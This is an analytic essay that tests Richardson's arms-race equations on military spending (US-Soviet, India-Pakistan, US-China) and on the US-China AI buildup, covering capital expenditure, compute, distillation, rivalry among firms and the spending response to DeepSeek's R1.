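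In some decisions of the period, people do seem to have stopped to think. Noren cites an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan of how the Pentagon used the CIA's dollar figures to judge defences against a Soviet nuclear attack. For every extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on attacking forces, the United States would have had to spend three dollars to protect 70% of its industry, or two to protect 60%. The studies showed that every combination of defences was a losing proposition. This calculation of how a rival would respond was an argument against building. A government that decides against a weapon because its rival would counter it looks the same in a table of budgets as one that pays no attention to its rival.

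### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have been rivals since independence in 1947 and have fought several wars. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, call them one of the few pairs for which researchers have consistently found a Richardson-type race, whereas results for the superpowers were ambiguous and depended heavily on how researchers set up the equation.

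The fullest case is in Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*. As Smith summarises it, there was evidence of a stable action-reaction process between the two countries' military spending, in constant dollars, from 1962 to 1997. After 1997 it seemed to break down, at about the time both countries went nuclear. ("Stable" here means that the coefficients stayed the same over time, not that the race levelled off.)

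Thirty-five years is a long run by the standards of this literature, and it reasonably counts in Richardson's favour. But a forecast from equations estimated in 1997 would have gone wrong almost immediately. The equations have constant coefficients, so they do not predict such a break. A nuclear weapon could plausibly change k, because a country that can destroy its rival's cities may care less about how many tanks the rival has. However, that is an explanation after the event, and the timing is the only evidence for it here.

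Researchers also disagree about the years when the relation held. Dunne and colleagues note that Oren, in 1994, based an alternative account on the level of hostility between the two countries, and that the apparent arms race disappears under this account. If a crisis over Kashmir makes both governments spend more, their budgets rise together even if neither looks at the other's spending. Richardson's grievance terms cannot represent this because they are constant, while the hostility changes from year to year.

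*Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) uses a different model of how the two budgets are related. Ordinary cointegration assumes that they return to their usual relation at the same speed from either direction. Asymmetric cointegration allows the speed to differ, so one country might close a gap quickly when it is behind and slowly when it is ahead. This resembles Rattinger's suggestion that governments respond to a rival's increases but not its cuts.

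Later estimates also differ over who reacts to whom, and some find that Pakistan follows India but India does not follow Pakistan. That would not be surprising, since India also has to consider China. If so, a runaway race between the two would be impossible in Richardson's model, for the same reason as in the superpower case, though Pakistan would still bear the cost of keeping up. Both sides are usually advised that restraint encourages restraint, but in this case Pakistan would respond to Indian cuts and India would not respond to Pakistani ones.

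### Other pairs and large groups of countries

Researchers have probably studied Greece and Turkey as much as India and Pakistan, but with less clear results. Dunne and colleagues report that numerous attempts to estimate an arms race between Greece and Turkey, using many kinds of model, have found no clear evidence of one. Dunne and Smith use this pair to illustrate Markov switching, a method closer to game theory. The researcher assumes that a country is always in one of a few conditions, such as high or low spending, rather than that its spending changes smoothly, and estimates the chances of its moving from one condition to another. *Arms races in the developing world* reports causality tests on several pairs of poorer countries, some of which seemed to be in arms races while others seemed not to be adversaries at all.

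That study was concerned with foreign aid. If two countries are in an arms race, aid that lets one of them buy more arms will lead the other to buy more as well. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each country eventually adds 60 pence for every pound the other adds, as in the stable example used earlier. If one country then decides to spend an extra £100 million, it ends up spending about £156 million more and its rival about £94 million more, or £250 million in all. (Dunne and colleagues attribute the whole multiplied increase to the first country, but their formula gives the total for both when only one makes the original increase.)

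Researchers estimate such an effect for a typical country by pooling data from many countries. Dunne and colleagues used figures for 136 countries from 1988 to 2003. To explain the share of its income that each country spent on its military, they used its national income, population, wars and degree of democracy. They also included the total military spending of its rivals and the spending of its whole "security web", meaning its neighbours and any other countries that affect its security, whether friendly or hostile.

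Rivals' spending had a positive but small and statistically insignificant effect, while the security web's spending had a positive and highly significant one. If Richardson was right, rivals' spending should have had the larger effect. Dunne and colleagues suggest that countries may be keeping up with their neighbours' latest equipment regardless of any threat. A regional shock could produce the same pattern. The result does not quite rule out a reaction to rivals, because rivals also belong to the security web. When both measures are in the equation, the one for rivals shows only whether a hostile neighbour's spending has a larger effect than any other neighbour's.

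Pooling also means assuming that every country reacts equally strongly, but Dunne and colleagues found large differences. They found no systematic pattern when they split the sample by income per head. If countries differ and the researcher assumes that they don't, the estimated influence of last year's budget comes out too high, which makes habit look more important than it is. Dunne and colleagues concluded that even two hostile powers' military spending may depend on their whole relationship and on events in their region, not simply on action and reaction.

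### The United States and China

Recent work on American and Chinese military spending has mostly compared each country's budget with its own economy. *A causality analysis. Military expenditures and economic growth in USA and China* (Gentilucci, 2021) covers 1989 to 2018 and starts from the hypothesis that China's military spending grew because its economy did, while American spending depended more on strategic decisions. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2026) compares the two countries over the same years with the same methods.

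Gentilucci's descriptive figures fit the domestic explanation. China's military spending rose throughout the period and reached $239 billion in 2018, against $634 billion for the United States. But as a share of national income, it fell from 2.5% in 1989 to 1.9% in 2018, and stayed near 2% for most of the years between. As a share of government spending, it fell from 12% in 2001 to 5.5% in 2018. A country that always spends 2% of its income on its forces, and whose economy grows by 9% a year, will double its military spending every eight years even if it does not react to any rival.

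Gentilucci also reports a correlation of 1.00 between China's military spending and its national income, and of 0.66 for the United States. The Chinese figure is weaker evidence than it seems, since both series rose steadily for thirty years. Keeping the military's share of national income steady was also a choice. China could have let that share shrink further as it grew richer, and a government that felt safe might have done so. Holding it near 2% while the economy multiplied in size gave China far more military power each decade, which may have been the intention.

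The shares of national income that the United States and China spent on their militaries had a correlation of 0.6, which Gentilucci considers fairly important. This is weak evidence that the countries were reacting to each other, because both shares fell after the Cold War ended and began to grow again around 1999. Gentilucci tests whether each country's spending follows its own national income, not whether it follows the other's spending. A Richardson test would need both countries' military budgets in the same equation. It would also need to account for China's neighbours and for American wars in the Middle East, which had a large effect on American spending after 2001 and little to do with China.

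### Total budgets or particular weapons

Smith reports that most surveys of this literature, including his own with Dunne, find only limited evidence in annual data for stable Richardson-type equations. Dunne and Smith add that theory gives no reason to expect the coefficients to stay constant, and that the evidence largely confirms that they change. They also think researchers can no longer study two countries without considering the wider strategic setting.

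Aboughoushe replies that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. He argues that an arms race consists of several smaller races, each between one weapon and the weapon the other side deploys to counter it. A test should therefore use the numbers of those weapons, and only for the years when they dominated military planning. He also built a new model that combines game theory, gradual adjustment towards a desired level, and rational expectations.

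He tested it on American and Soviet nuclear warheads. For warheads on submarines, from 1972 to 1987, he found an action-reaction race. For warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles, from 1960 to 1971, he found that the two countries interacted strongly but not in the same way. For all strategic warheads combined, including those on bombers, he found no apparent interaction from 1967 to 1984.

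If their budgets are fixed, two countries can react to each other's submarines and missiles but not to each other's total spending. Suppose each country spends £100 million every year because that is what its parliament will allow. One moves £10 million from bombers to submarines, and the next year the other does the same with £6 million in reply. The second country has changed what it buys in response to the first, but both totals are still £100 million, so no statistical method could detect the reaction from the totals.

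Comparing weapons of the same kind can also miss a reaction. A government that sees its rival building submarines may buy aircraft to hunt them. Comparing the two submarine fleets would then show no reaction, while comparing total budgets might. Smith's example of a race between unlike weapons is castle design against siege equipment, where counting each side's castles would have revealed little. Aboughoushe's theory is about weapons and counter-weapons, but his tests compare warheads of the same kind. That makes sense for land-based missiles, which can destroy each other in their silos, but less sense for submarines, whose missiles are poor weapons against other submarines at sea. His submarine results may therefore be closer to imitation.

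Aboughoushe's positive results also rest on short series (sixteen years for submarines and twelve for land-based missiles) and on a choice of weapons and dates that another researcher might have made differently. During the submarine years both navies were fitting missiles with several warheads each, and the two governments signed their first agreement to limit missile launchers in 1972. A shared technology or a treaty could make the two series move together without either side reacting to the other's latest deployment. But Aboughoushe chose the periods for a military reason that others can check, and warheads are a better measure than roubles in at least one respect, because the 1976 revision nearly doubled the estimate of what Soviet forces cost but left the CIA's count of them almost unchanged.

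The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Dunne and Smith doubt that one equation with constant coefficients can describe a rivalry for long. Aboughoushe has to analyze each weapon over its own period, because a reaction to land-based missiles in the 1960s need not continue once submarines matter more. If he is right, the coefficients of an equation fitted to any overall total will change whenever the most important weapon does, and Dunne and Smith did find that the coefficients change.

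His results therefore support the idea of action and reaction more than they support Richardson's equations, which describe the size of a build-up. If domestic politics fixes a country's total military spending and the rival affects only what the country buys, the two can react strongly to each other without a runaway arms race. A government that gives up one weapon may persuade its rival to give up the matching one, but the rival will probably spend the money on something else.

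## What would be counted for AI: spending, compute and whose they are

Researchers who studied the Cold War got different results depending on whether they counted budgets or warheads. AI has more possible measures, and they differ more from one another. The main candidates for x and y are capital expenditure (the money firms spend on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips), private investment in AI companies, government and military budgets, and compute (the computing power available for training and running AI models).

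### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) puts 2026 spending by five firms at up to $828 billion, while the rating agency Moody's expects six firms to spend over $785 billion. Moody's estimates that the leading Chinese technology companies spent about $65 billion in 2025 and will spend $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026).

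The American figures are the best documented of the candidates because they come from the companies' official filings. But they cover more than AI, and the research group Epoch AI, which compiles them, notes that the firms do not disclose how much goes to AI. Amazon, for example, spent $134.7 billion in 2025, and nearly $40 billion of that went to its retail business, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

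The firms also define capital expenditure differently. Microsoft includes equipment it acquires on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit, while Google's parent, Alphabet, reports only cash payments. Platformonomics counts $118 billion for Microsoft in 2025, including about $29 billion in finance leases. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives $83 billion, and the leases probably explain most of the gap. For the big four together, Platformonomics counts $416 billion in 2025, whereas Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion. Neither total would include most of the cost of a data centre that a firm has others build and then rents, as Meta is doing in Louisiana and Texas.

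The Chinese figures are much less reliable. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and probably the biggest spender, is a private company. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, while the Chinese portal 网易 (NetEase) reports a plan to spend 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) that year. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* says Chinese technology firms have invested roughly $67 billion since 2022, hardly more than Moody's counts for 2025 alone. Aberdeen warns that such figures may understate China's spending.

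Even the listed companies' figures change sharply from quarter to quarter. Alibaba's spending fell from 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 to 50.5 billion in the third, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Tencent's rose over the same period from 52.8 billion to 81.4 billion, the latter figure from 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Of the 59.3 billion yuan Tencent paid out in the second quarter, about 51.4 billion was prepayment for computing power, according to 网易. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that the company expects these prepayments to shrink and in some quarters even to reverse. If Tencent's payments were taken as its level of arms, it would therefore appear to disarm just as the equipment arrived.

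### Private investment and government budgets

The website *US vs China*, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, puts private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China, a ratio of 23 to 1. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) gives an American figure of $109.1 billion for the year before and a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. A few very large funding rounds probably explain why the ratio nearly doubled. According to data cited in The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took about two thirds of the world's venture funding for AI.

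This measure leaves out spending that established companies fund from their own profits, which is how Google and Tencent have financed much of their building. It also overlaps with capital expenditure. If investors give OpenAI $10 billion, OpenAI spends it renting computers from Microsoft, and Microsoft buys those computers, adding the two measures counts the same machines twice.

Government budgets would be closest to what Richardson used, but they are the hardest to find. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, most of it for drones, and China publishes no comparable figure. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues mention an $8 billion Chinese national fund for the AI industry and an $11 billion technology fund at a state-owned bank. These are one-off announcements of multi-year spending, so they cannot provide a yearly series. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*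 (2026) points out that neither government has an incentive to disclose its progress or constraints.

### Installed compute

Compute is a closer measure than spending of what a rival might fear. Analysts usually express it in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (the big four and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

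These estimates are based on chip sales and leave out chips smuggled into China. They also count chips by the owner's nationality, though a company may build its data centres in another country, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. An older estimate in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), also credited to Epoch AI, gives China 15%, and using it would treble China's level.

The comparison is very different for electrical capacity. JPMorganChase puts American data centres at 53.7 gigawatts and Chinese ones at 31.9. It also cites an estimate that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be idle for lack of advanced chips.

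| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | $416bn (four firms) | $65bn | 6 |
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 |
| AI compute owned, end of 2025 | 71% (five firms) | just over 5% | 14 |
| Data-centre capacity | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | 1.7 |

Spending and compute do not stay in proportion, so choosing between them is more than a change of unit. A change of unit alone would not affect whether a race is stable. Counterpoint Research's *Global Annual Cloud Service Provider Capex Share* puts Chinese cloud companies' share of spending at 5% in 2023 and 9% in 2025, whereas Epoch AI finds that China's share of compute has fallen over time. The two measures would therefore give different coefficients.

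### Yearly spending or accumulated stock

Capital expenditure is a flow, measured per year, while installed compute is a stock. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers every year and each server lasts six years, the useful life Google reports for its own. If x is annual spending, it stays at $60 billion, so dx/dt is zero and the buildup is over by that measure. If x is the stock of working servers, valued at purchase price, it starts at zero, grows by $60 billion a year and levels off at $360 billion after six years, when purchases only replace servers that wear out.

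The choice also changes what the equation claims. Let S be one side's stock, R its rival's and s the first side's yearly spending, with a fraction δ of the stock wearing out each year. The stock then grows at s − δS. If Richardson's equation holds for stocks,

dS/dt = kR − aS + g

and spending must be

s = kR + (δ − a)S + g

In the simplest case, the only fatigue is equipment wearing out, so a equals δ and spending is kR + g. A rival that stopped buying would still cause the other side to spend for as long as the rival's machines lasted.

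Now suppose that the equation holds for yearly spending instead, with r as the rival's:

ds/dt = kr − as + g

Adding this up over time gives

s = kR − aS + gt + constant

where R and S are now everything that each side has bought since the start. The grievance term has become gt, which grows every year. A steady grievance in the spending version is therefore the same as an ever-growing one in the stock version.

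During a long exponential boom the two versions look alike, because the stock ends up growing at the same rate as the spending. In 2025 the two growth rates still differed. The big four's spending rose by 66%, while the total they had ever spent rose by about a third, to $1.6 trillion. The rates will also differ if spending stops growing. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows forecasts of $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030 for the largest American firms. If those are right, the buildup will level off in 2027 when measured by spending, but continue for years when measured by the number of machines.

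Neither measure includes firms' commitments to future spending. Five American firms have made more than $3 trillion of these commitments, for data centres, leases and energy, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. They are like weapons on order, which a careful government would count as if they had already been delivered. A rival might react to the commitments years before they appear as capital expenditure.

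### Why spending is not capability

Part of the recent growth in spending comes from higher prices. In the first seven months of 2026, the value of China's integrated circuit imports rose by 58% but the volume by only about 8%, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. The average chip therefore cost about 46% more. Better chips may explain some of that increase, but the price of memory rose sharply. Alibaba also gave higher component prices as one reason its spending grew, 饶 reports. Richardson's equations would count the extra cost as extra arms.

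Better algorithms have the opposite effect, since they add capability that doesn't show up in any budget. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million hours of chip time, against 30.8 million for a comparable model from Meta. The chips were not identical, but they were similar enough for an elevenfold difference to matter. According to Fitzgerald, Meta expects to make its latest model, Muse, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it did so on a constant budget, x would not change.

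Not all the compute goes into the most advanced models, either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Much of the rest runs other cloud services, search and advertising.

American firms lead Chinese ones by far more in spending than in capability. BOFIT cites one estimate that American firms invested about ten times as much as Chinese firms in data centres in 2025, and another that Chinese models are only about seven months behind the leading American ones.

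A follower can also gain from what the leader has spent through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

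Whoever is right about its size, the effect is awkward for Richardson's model. Let X be the leader's capability and Y the follower's. The follower has more to copy when it is further behind, so copying adds something like

L(X − Y)

to dY/dt. This is the same term as in Richardson's rivalry version. A test on capability scores would therefore find that Chinese AI improves faster when American AI is further ahead, and a researcher could easily mistake this for a reaction. It would be true even if nobody in China was afraid of the United States or had decided to spend an extra yuan because of it.

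If the leader slowed down, the follower would slow down under either explanation, because it felt less threatened in Richardson's account and because there was less to copy in the other. With copying, the follower would slow down whether or not it wanted to. It might even spend more to make up for the loss, and its capability and spending would then move in opposite directions.

Published models have the same effect without any dispute, and they can benefit either side. According to BOFIT, four of the five best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. An American firm that builds on one of these models gains from Chinese spending.

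### Whose spending it is

Richardson's parties were governments that paid for their own arms. Most of the money in AI belongs to companies, which compete with others in their own country and often sell to their competitors. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from firms such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google develops its own AI and also rents computers to its competitor Anthropic. Those machines could be counted as Google's, because it owns them, or as Anthropic's, because it uses them. The choice matters a great deal for a race between companies but makes no difference for a race between countries, since both companies are American.

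There is still a case for treating countries as the parties. JPMorganChase argues that AI companies' success will increasingly depend on how their countries fare, and governments decide who may buy the best chips. Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2026 that changing rules on computing power around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term building targets, 饶 reports. In Richardson's equations, a country can affect a rival's arms only by provoking or reassuring it, but the United States can also reduce China's compute by refusing to sell it chips. If the United States restricted sales more as its lead grew, the estimate of China's reaction coefficient could even be negative.

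Adding up each country's companies also hides how they react to one another. Suppose five American firms each follow Richardson's equation, with the same reaction coefficient k towards each of the other four, the same fatigue a and the same grievance g. Adding the five equations gives, for their total X,

dX/dt = (4k − a)X + 5g

With k at 0.2 and a at 0.1, the coefficient on X is +0.7. In the national figures, the United States would appear to have negative fatigue, as though its spending grew faster the more it already spent, and China would not be needed to explain any of the growth. Anyone testing the equations with countries as the parties would wrongly attribute the growth to domestic causes, even though the firms were reacting to rivals.

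### Richardson's procedure on AI spending

Repeating Richardson's graph of yearly changes against midpoint levels for the United States and China requires annual capital expenditure figures for both countries, counted in the same way. No such series exists for China. The closest substitute is Counterpoint Research's yearly shares, which start in 2022, are given in whole percentages and include only Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent by name among Chinese firms. Combining these shares with Vanguard's American totals gives estimates of Chinese spending of about $10 billion in 2022, $8 billion in 2023, $21 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025. Moody's figure for 2025 is more than 50% higher.

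The reconstruction is good enough to show that a combined graph would add very little. The graph has only three points, and its best-fitting line has a slope of 0.95 a year, compared with 0.96 for the American figures alone over the same three intervals. When one side spends ten times as much as the other, its spending makes up most of the total.

The American series is longer. By Vanguard's figures, spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $131 billion the next year and $159 billion the year after. It slipped to $154 billion in 2023, then jumped to $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Vanguard does not name the firms, but its totals are close to other counts of spending by the largest American firms.

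| Interval | Midpoint level ($bn) | Change ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 114 | 34 |
| 2021–22 | 145 | 28 |
| 2022–23 | 156.5 | −5 |
| 2023–24 | 197.5 | 87 |
| 2024–25 | 328.5 | 175 |

The best-fitting line through these five points has a slope of 0.77 a year and an intercept of −$82 billion a year, and it crosses zero at a level of about $106 billion. Richardson's slope for 1909 to 1913 was 0.73. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, and the fit is much worse than his, with an R-squared of 0.85 rather than 0.999. For 2022–23, the line gives a rise of $39 billion, but spending fell by $5 billion.

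The result also depends heavily on the last data point. Without it, the slope is 0.63 and R-squared drops to 0.33. Adding Vanguard's figure of $777 billion for 2026, which is partly a forecast, gives a slope of 0.74 and raises R-squared to 0.97. R-squared rises because one very large value far to the right dominates the fit, while the early points are as scattered as before.

The choice of definition matters too. Platformonomics' totals for the big four, which include finance leases, are $251 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025. Its *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) gives $155 billion for 2023. These three totals give only two points on Richardson's graph, and the line through them has a slope of 0.53. Epoch AI fitted steady exponential growth to quarterly figures for five firms from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, and found a rate of 72% a year. On Richardson's graph, steady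 growth at that rate is a line through the origin, also with a slope of 0.53.

If the five points had fallen exactly on the line, the part of spending above about $106 billion would have grown in proportion to its own size. Richardson would have called the $106 billion "goodwill". But it is close to what the firms spent in 2020, before the AI boom, so it more likely reflects their ordinary business of warehouses, search engines and cloud storage.

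Even a perfect fit to a straight line would not have shown that rivals were reacting to each other, and Richardson's line did not show this either. The slope for the American series alone is not k − a, because the graph omits China's spending. Five firms could produce a slope of 0.77 by reacting only to each other, if k were 0.22 and a were 0.1, or by ignoring each other and reinvesting money from eager customers.

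The figures make it look unlikely that American firms are reacting only to China's spending. If they were, and China always spent 16% as much as they did (the 2025 ratio, using Moody's figure), the slope would be 0.16k − a. For the slope to reach 0.77 without negative fatigue, k would have to be at least 4.8, so every $1 billion of yearly Chinese spending would make American firms raise their yearly spending by $4.8 billion a year. For the budgets of 1909 to 1913, k had to be at least 0.73. A reaction to Chinese capability is more plausible, because the gap in capability is much smaller, but it can't be tested with a graph of spending.

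Extending the line gives about $810 billion for 2026, not far above the $777 billion that Vanguard shows. Starting from $777 billion, it gives about $1.6 trillion for 2027, well above the $1.1 trillion that analysts forecast.

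## Whether AI spending responds to a rival's

American AI spending might have grown just as fast without China, so the growth is not evidence of a reaction to China. A country's response to a surprise is more informative. Under Richardson's equation, if one side learns that its rival's level is J higher than it had believed, its own rate of arming should immediately rise by kJ and stay higher for as long as it faces the higher level. A researcher would then have to rule out growing demand, higher chip prices and earlier plans as explanations for the rise.

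AI companies make such a test easier by telling investors several times a year how much they expect to spend. Actual spending changes slowly because data centres take a long time to build, but a forecast can change within weeks. Governments are harder to test because their strategies often include no spending figures, and they can talk about a race for years without spending money on it.

### DeepSeek's release in January 2025

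On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes something of a panic in the United States. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited it in arguing for strong export controls. JPMorganChase calls it a "forcing event" that revealed a far narrower gap than many had expected. The release suits the test because American beliefs about China's level changed more suddenly than the level itself.

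It is less clear which way the surprise should have pushed American spending. Chinese capability was higher than Americans had thought, but it had also been cheap to develop. DeepSeek had said the chip time for training the model underlying R1 cost less than $6 million. American firms should have decided to spend more if they react to Chinese capability, but they had no reason to if they react to Chinese spending. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on 27 January, largely because shareholders feared that AI firms would need fewer chips and so spend less.

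The firms did not cut back. Their own statements to investors and the public give this picture:

| Firm | Capital expenditure in 2024 | Outlook before R1 | Outlook after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $56bn (year to June) | about $80bn on AI data centres in the year to June 2025 (3 January) | still on track for $80bn (February) |
| Meta | $39bn | "significant" growth (October) | $60–65bn (24 January) |
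| Alphabet | $53bn | a rise, but probably a smaller one in percentage terms than in 2024 (October) | about $75bn (4 February) |
| Amazon | $83bn | more than in 2024 (October) | about $100bn (6 February) |

Alphabet's $75 billion looks most like a reaction to R1, because Alphabet announced it only 15 days later and analysts had expected less than $60 billion. But it meant that capital expenditure would grow by 43%, down from 63% in 2024, which is consistent with what the company had said in October. Microsoft is the clearest test, because it was the only one of the four to publish a figure before R1, and it did not change that figure.

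The day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. A project of that size takes far longer than a day to arrange, so its timing is not evidence that it was a reaction to R1.

A slower reaction is harder to rule out. Alphabet raised its spending forecast to $85 billion in July 2025, citing demand from cloud customers. Meta had raised its own in April, citing more data centres and more expensive hardware. If R1 had given spending a large and lasting push, growth should have sped up from early 2025. Yet Epoch AI describes spending by the five largest spenders with a single growth rate of 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) also dates the jump in capital expenditure at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft to 2023. A modest reaction could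 still be too small to see in the quarterly figures.

Even a clear acceleration would have been ambiguous. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to R1 by predicting that people would use far more AI as it got cheaper. If he was right, a Chinese advance can raise American spending by increasing demand for AI, and a researcher would find a positive k even if no American firm felt threatened.

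In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities that had escaped the best human experts. JPMorganChase reports that some in China called it a "reverse DeepSeek". Between the second and third quarters, Tencent's capital expenditure rose and Alibaba's fell, so there is no sign of a common reaction, although two firms over two quarters are too small a sample to rule one out.

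### What the firms say they are responding to

American firms mostly cite customer demand when they explain their AI spending to investors. Alphabet said in February 2025 that it had ended the previous year with more demand for cloud computing than it could supply, and Amazon also described strong demand. The firms refer to competitors less directly. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much.

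Companies also mention China when they discuss AI spending, but seldom as the reason for a particular sum. Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that the world would adopt an open-source standard for AI and that it should be an American one. He had announced $60–65 billion in capital expenditure five days before the call, and he told investors it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for such spending.

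Firms have reasons to explain their spending differently to different audiences. Shareholders want to hear that customers will pay for the data centres. Officials who decide on permits and export rules may be more interested in China. Microsoft announced its $80 billion in an essay on American policy that warned of Chinese competition abroad, while its finance chief talked to investors mainly about demand. According to JPMorganChase, leading AI firms have also told Washington that export restrictions cost them revenue they need to stay at the frontier, an argument that treats the Chinese threat as a reason to let American companies sell more to China.

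*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the cloud companies' capital expenditure as partly defensive, because a firm that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. In the paper's analysis, the investment pays for itself only if each year's AI revenue covers that year's share of the equipment's cost, the running costs and a return on the capital. A firm that kept building when its own forecasts failed this condition would be reacting to its rivals in something like the way Richardson described. Outsiders don't have those forecasts, though, so they couldn't distinguish such a firm from one that was too optimistic about its customers.

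### Rivalry among American firms

The historian Niall Ferguson, in a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from one between two superpowers. The timing of the spending boom fits the race among companies better. The boom followed a surprise from an American company, OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". The largest firms' combined spending fell slightly over 2023 as a whole but was growing rapidly by the second half of the year.

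ChatGPT revealed a strong competitor and a huge market at the same time, so it is not a clean test either. Meta's spending helps to separate the two. At the beginning of 2025 Meta had no cloud business, so demand from customers waiting to rent its computers cannot explain why it planned to increase its capital expenditure by 53–66%, compared with 43% at Alphabet and about 20% at Amazon. Fear of falling behind OpenAI and Google could explain it, although Meta also uses AI to sell advertising, which could account for part of the increase.

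Competition doesn't always lead to more investment. *Power Couple?*, a 2026 paper on AI and renewable energy, has a model with two developers in which competition can reduce what each earns from extra capability. *Power Couple?* (2026) is about electricity as much as rivalry, but ordinary economics gives the same result. Suppose two firms rent out computing capacity x and y, each unit costs c, and the price is A − x − y. The first firm's profit is

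x(A − x − y − c)

which is greatest when x = (A − c − y)/2. For every unit the rival adds, the firm wants half a unit *less*, because the rival's capacity has driven down the price. Its reaction coefficient is negative. For k to be positive, being behind has to cost a firm something more, such as losing most of the market to the leader.

If American firms react strongly to one another, the many-party result makes the foreign reaction much less important. The five identical American firms in the earlier example, with reaction coefficients of 0.2 and fatigue of 0.1, approach growth of 70% a year by reacting only to one another. If China is added as a single party with the same fatigue, and each firm and China react to each other with a coefficient of 0.05, growth rises only to about 72%. If one of the five American firms then dropped out, growth would slow to about 52%.

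These coefficients are invented, and a stronger foreign reaction would narrow the gap. But if the real coefficients are similar, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would barely slow the buildup unless it also restrained the American firms. American officials who explain the buildup as a response to China would be describing a small part of it.

### Government plans

The White House published *Winning the Race* on 23 July 2025. Three days later, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, opened a conference in Shanghai with a plan for global AI governance and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The American defence policy think tank NIPP (2026) presents this as Beijing's response. But the Chinese government can hardly have designed an international organisation in three days, and NIPP itself calls the substantive proposals familiar. If it was a response, it was diplomatic and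 involved no change in spending.

The American plan did not include new money either, since only Congress can appropriate it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists among the plan's aims wider access to compute, support for open models, exports of complete American AI systems to allies, and stronger enforcement of chip controls. Most of these change what companies are allowed to do or can do easily.

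China's current plans go back to 2017, when the government set targets of catching up with the leading countries by 2020, making major breakthroughs by 2025 and becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. JPMorganChase describes the new Five-Year Plan as a stronger commitment to that course, with more emphasis on self-reliance in chips and computing power. Chinese spending to meet the 2017 targets cannot be a reaction to the American plan of 2025. But the targets may themselves have been a reaction to the success of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. Sixteen months before China adopted them, AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, which made a great impression in East Asia.

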